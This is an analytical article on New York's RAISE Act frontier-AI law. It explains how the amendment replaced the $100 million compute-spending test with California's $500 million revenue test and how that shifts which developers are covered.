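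These are counts of models, and one company may release several. They also leave out the $100 million condition, which would exclude more models if computing became cheaper. A later count is hard to make because most laboratories keep their training compute secret. Available evidence suggests that the largest models grew more slowly than expected. Epoch AI found this for the leading models of 2025, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that outside estimates were too high for at least one major developer. This evidence doesn't refute a forecast for 2028, especially as Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

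A fixed threshold can become both too strict and too lenient. As budgets grow, more models exceed it, including some that are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms let developers build models below it that are as capable as the frontier models of a year or two before. Cheaper computing also lets developers build more capable models below the dollar threshold, although chip prices sometimes rise, as they did in late 2026.

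Which error matters more depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the main danger is a particular ability, such as giving a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability becomes cheaper to produce. If the greatest danger comes from new abilities that nobody has yet studied, the threshold should rise with the largest models. Kumar and Manning examined a rising threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would have suited the sponsors' aim of regulating only a few companies, but it would have stopped covering models as capable as those it once regulated, even if they were still dangerous.

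The RAISE Act as passed gave no agency the power to change its thresholds and did not index the dollar amounts to inflation, so any change required another bill. The amendment of March 2026 removed the $100 million condition but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. But McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

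## Why did a revenue test replace the spending test, and who is covered differently?

The revenue test came to New York as part of Governor Hochul's proposal to rewrite the RAISE Act on the model of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California's governor signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 already used annual revenue to decide which developers were large. Most of the public argument was about whether New York should match California, and very little was about compute cost.

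### The December deal

Technology companies "aggressively asserted their views", according to Berman and Oberfield, two lawyers at a New York firm, and Hochul tempered the bill as a result. Fines and deadlines were among the main points in the bargaining. Opponents tried and failed to extend the time for reporting an incident from 72 hours to as many as 15 days, closer to California's rule. They had more success narrowing the incidents a developer had to report. Under the act as passed, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the amended act requires a report only if the theft led to death or injury. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, DWT notes, but the agreed text allows $3 million for repeat violations.

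In her approval memo, No. 76 of 2025, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The memo lists the agreed changes: safety frameworks with standardized criteria, the 72-hour reporting rule, an allowance for incidents involving models that an outsider has modified, and a new state office. Neither compute cost nor revenue appears in that list. The complaint about specificity could fit the old definition, which didn't explain what a "final training run" was, but Hochul directed it at the compliance obligations, so it would be a guess to read it as a reason for dropping the spending test.

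Supporters of the deal argued for uniformity. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, said that aligning with California would reduce "patchwork policy" and create clearer expectations for companies working across state lines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed having similar laws in two large states, although OpenAI still preferred a single national standard. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, expected companies that complied with SB 53 to be "most of the way there" in New York.

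This is a good argument for having the same test in both states. With different tests, a developer would have to track both its compute cost and its revenue, and could count as large in New York but not in California. But the argument would have supported whatever test California had chosen, so it isn't a reason to think that revenue identifies dangerous developers better than compute cost does.

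### How California arrived at revenue

California's SB 53 also started with a compute-cost test. An early 2025 version defined a developer as someone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of compute, valued at US cloud prices. The June report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended counting operations rather than dollars. By July the bill used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

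The revenue test was added to SB 53 only in September, shortly before the legislature passed the bill. Among developers above 10^26 operations, it gave those with revenue above $500 million more duties than the rest. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that general measures of a company's size could miss small but influential laboratories, and revenue is such a measure. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by giving the smaller developers some duties too.

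### What the amended act says

The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it. In the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model qualifies.

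A startup that spends $1 million fine-tuning someone else's frontier model does not become a "frontier developer" by doing so, even though this rule puts the finished model above 10^26 operations. The definition covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The person need only have begun the training, so a company can become a frontier developer months before it has a finished model.

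A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue can come from any source, so a frontier developer controlled by a supermarket group with $20 billion in sales is covered even if it has no revenue of its own.

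Grouping affiliates reduces a weakness of the spending test, whose threshold a company could avoid by dividing itself up. But an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory, and the act does not define control. A technology company with a 30 percent stake and some board seats could argue that it has influence but not control.

All frontier developers, large or small, have three main duties:

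- When they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, they must publish a transparency report. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.
- They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
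- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarize those assessments. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. None of this replaces the original act's ban on deploying a model that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Atleson called that kind of obligation "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

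The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties also apply when a large developer breaks its own framework. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the act sets no penalty for it. The attorney general would have to use another law, and the amended act leaves existing remedies in place.

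The exemption for academic research now covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State, whereas the original act exempted them regardless of location. The amended act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides shared computing for research in the state.

The table compares the definitions in the two California bills and the two versions of New York's act.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
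|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in December 2025, then replaced | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Operations threshold | 10^26 | 10^26, except for distilled models | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Dollar test | $100 million in compute for the model | $100 million in compute for a full-size model, and in total | $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties | Same as SB 53 |
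| Models made from other models | Fine-tuned, above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Distilled, above $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Developers below the dollar test | No duties | No duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Universities | No exception | Exempt for academic research | No broad exception | New York institutions exempt for academic research |

The last two columns are nearly identical. New York's and California's laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's main additions are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, and a register of large developers.

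### Whose coverage changes

The new test makes little difference to whether the largest AI companies are covered. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register. The change matters more for companies that have either high compute spending or high revenue, but not both. The examples below are invented and assume that all the models are available in New York.

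A young laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no customers might train one model for $150 million. The spending test would have made it a large developer, with every duty in the act. Under the revenue test, it would be only a frontier developer. It would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not have to register or write a framework, and the act's fines would not apply to it. This seems the hardest of the changes to reconcile with the act's purpose, because having few paying customers does not make a laboratory's model less dangerous.

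If the laboratory's product then succeeds, the laboratory enters the upper tier late, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. If revenue is $300 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028, the laboratory stays in the lower tier throughout 2028 and moves to the upper tier on 1 January 2029. A company leaves the upper tier the year after its revenue falls below $500 million, even if its most powerful model is still in use, whereas under the spending test past spending counted permanently.

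The amended act covers some companies that the original would not have. For example, a software company with $2 billion in revenue might train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on B200 chips. At $5.52 per chip-hour and the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, the compute would cost about $94 million, which is below the original act's $100 million threshold. Under the amended act, the company would be a large frontier developer. Cheaper computing would widen the difference between the two versions, because coverage no longer depends on the price of a training run.

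The amended act does not cover developers that only distil other companies' models, whatever their revenue, unless one of their models used more than 10^26 operations. The company with seventeen distilled frontier models at $6 million each was a large developer under the spending test, with a total of $102 million, but it has no duties under the amended act if none of its models exceeds that threshold. The change removes the clause that Bores said was largely a response to DeepSeek. A large company's own distilled models are also exempt if they fall below the threshold, so it can release a distilled copy of its flagship without a transparency report.

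The amendment also dropped the rule that a company buying full rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. The buyer now becomes a frontier developer only if it has trained such a model itself. But if a company buys the whole laboratory, the laboratory becomes its affiliate, and the buyer's revenue counts towards the laboratory's total.

The amendment also narrowed coverage of specialized models. The original act covered any AI model above its thresholds, so it would have applied to a $150 million model trained with more than 10^26 operations solely to design proteins. The amended act applies only to models "designed for generality of output", which probably excludes such a model. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small specialized models might be as dangerous as large general ones, therefore applies to large specialized models as well.

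Some universities outside New York appear to have new duties under the amended act. Suppose a private university in another state has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for academic research. The original act exempted that work, but the amended act does not. The university appears to be a large frontier developer because "gross revenues" is not limited to commercial income. A New York university doing the same research remains exempt.

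The amended act drops the $100 million condition but still requires no transparency report for models that reach the frontier on fewer than 10^26 operations, even if their developer has billions in revenue.

### Was the spending test ever in force?

On a literal reading, the spending test was in effect for eight days, from 19 March 2026 until 27 March, when Hochul signed an amendment moving the starting date to 1 January 2027. The amendment took effect immediately, but it has no clause applying the new date to the days already past.

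Other evidence suggests that the original act did not take effect on the earlier date. Both houses had passed the amendment by 11 March, so the legislature had agreed to the later date before the earlier one arrived. The amendment's new definitions take effect "on the same date" as the original act, which makes sense only if the original act had not taken effect. While the amendment was still in committee, Atleson said he did not think anybody in the state government was "treating that date as real", and described the signed version as a placeholder.

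It is therefore unclear whether the test was ever legally in force. If it was, it mattered only to a large developer that deployed a frontier model, or had a safety incident to report, during that week. From 27 March until the end of 2026, neither version imposes duties.

### Registration

The Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, runs the new office, known as DIGIT. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. From that date they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement.

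The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 percent. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change, and must pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

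DIGIT must publish a list of registered companies; the act as passed had no similar requirement. Companies still decide for themselves whether to register, but an outsider can compare the list with published accounts and ask why a company is missing. This is harder with private companies, which often keep their revenue secret, and outsiders might not know whether a model has passed 10^26 operations.

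DIGIT can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It can also recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. The act gives DIGIT no express power to alter either threshold, so the $500 million figure, like the $100 million one before it, will stay the same until the legislature changes it.

### Other states and Congress

Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. Congress could still override all three states. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides it.

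In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would restrict state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also borrowed California's revenue test. Roll Call (2026) reports that its requirement to publish a safety framework would apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. If Congress passed such a bill, the revenue test could outlast the state laws that introduced it. In July Obernolte released the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. In November, Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, was still citing the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to act.

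### Proposals to count spending again

Snyder was speaking about the RAISE Act 2.0, whose $1 billion test would count a company's spending on frontier model development over three years. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, explains that the wider definition is meant to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a public product and might otherwise not be covered.

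The bill would close only part of that gap. It would cover a laboratory that has spent $1.2 billion on models it has never sold, but probably not the one that trained a single model for $150 million, unless that laboratory had spent several times as much on other development. But a test based on all development spending would be harder to avoid than the old one, which excluded spending before the final training run. A company that spent $900 million on experiments and $120 million on the final run would have counted only the $120 million under the original act, but would count all of it under the new bill if "development" includes experiments.

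Two other proposals from 2026, one by Anthropic and one in Massachusetts, would combine the two approaches by covering any company whose AI revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. Counting AI revenue rather than all revenue would exclude the supermarket group's sales, while counting research spending would bring in a rich laboratory with no customers. The objection is that as the cost of competing in AI rises, startups may soon exceed these thresholds and face the same duties as much larger companies, possibly before they have any income to pay for compliance.
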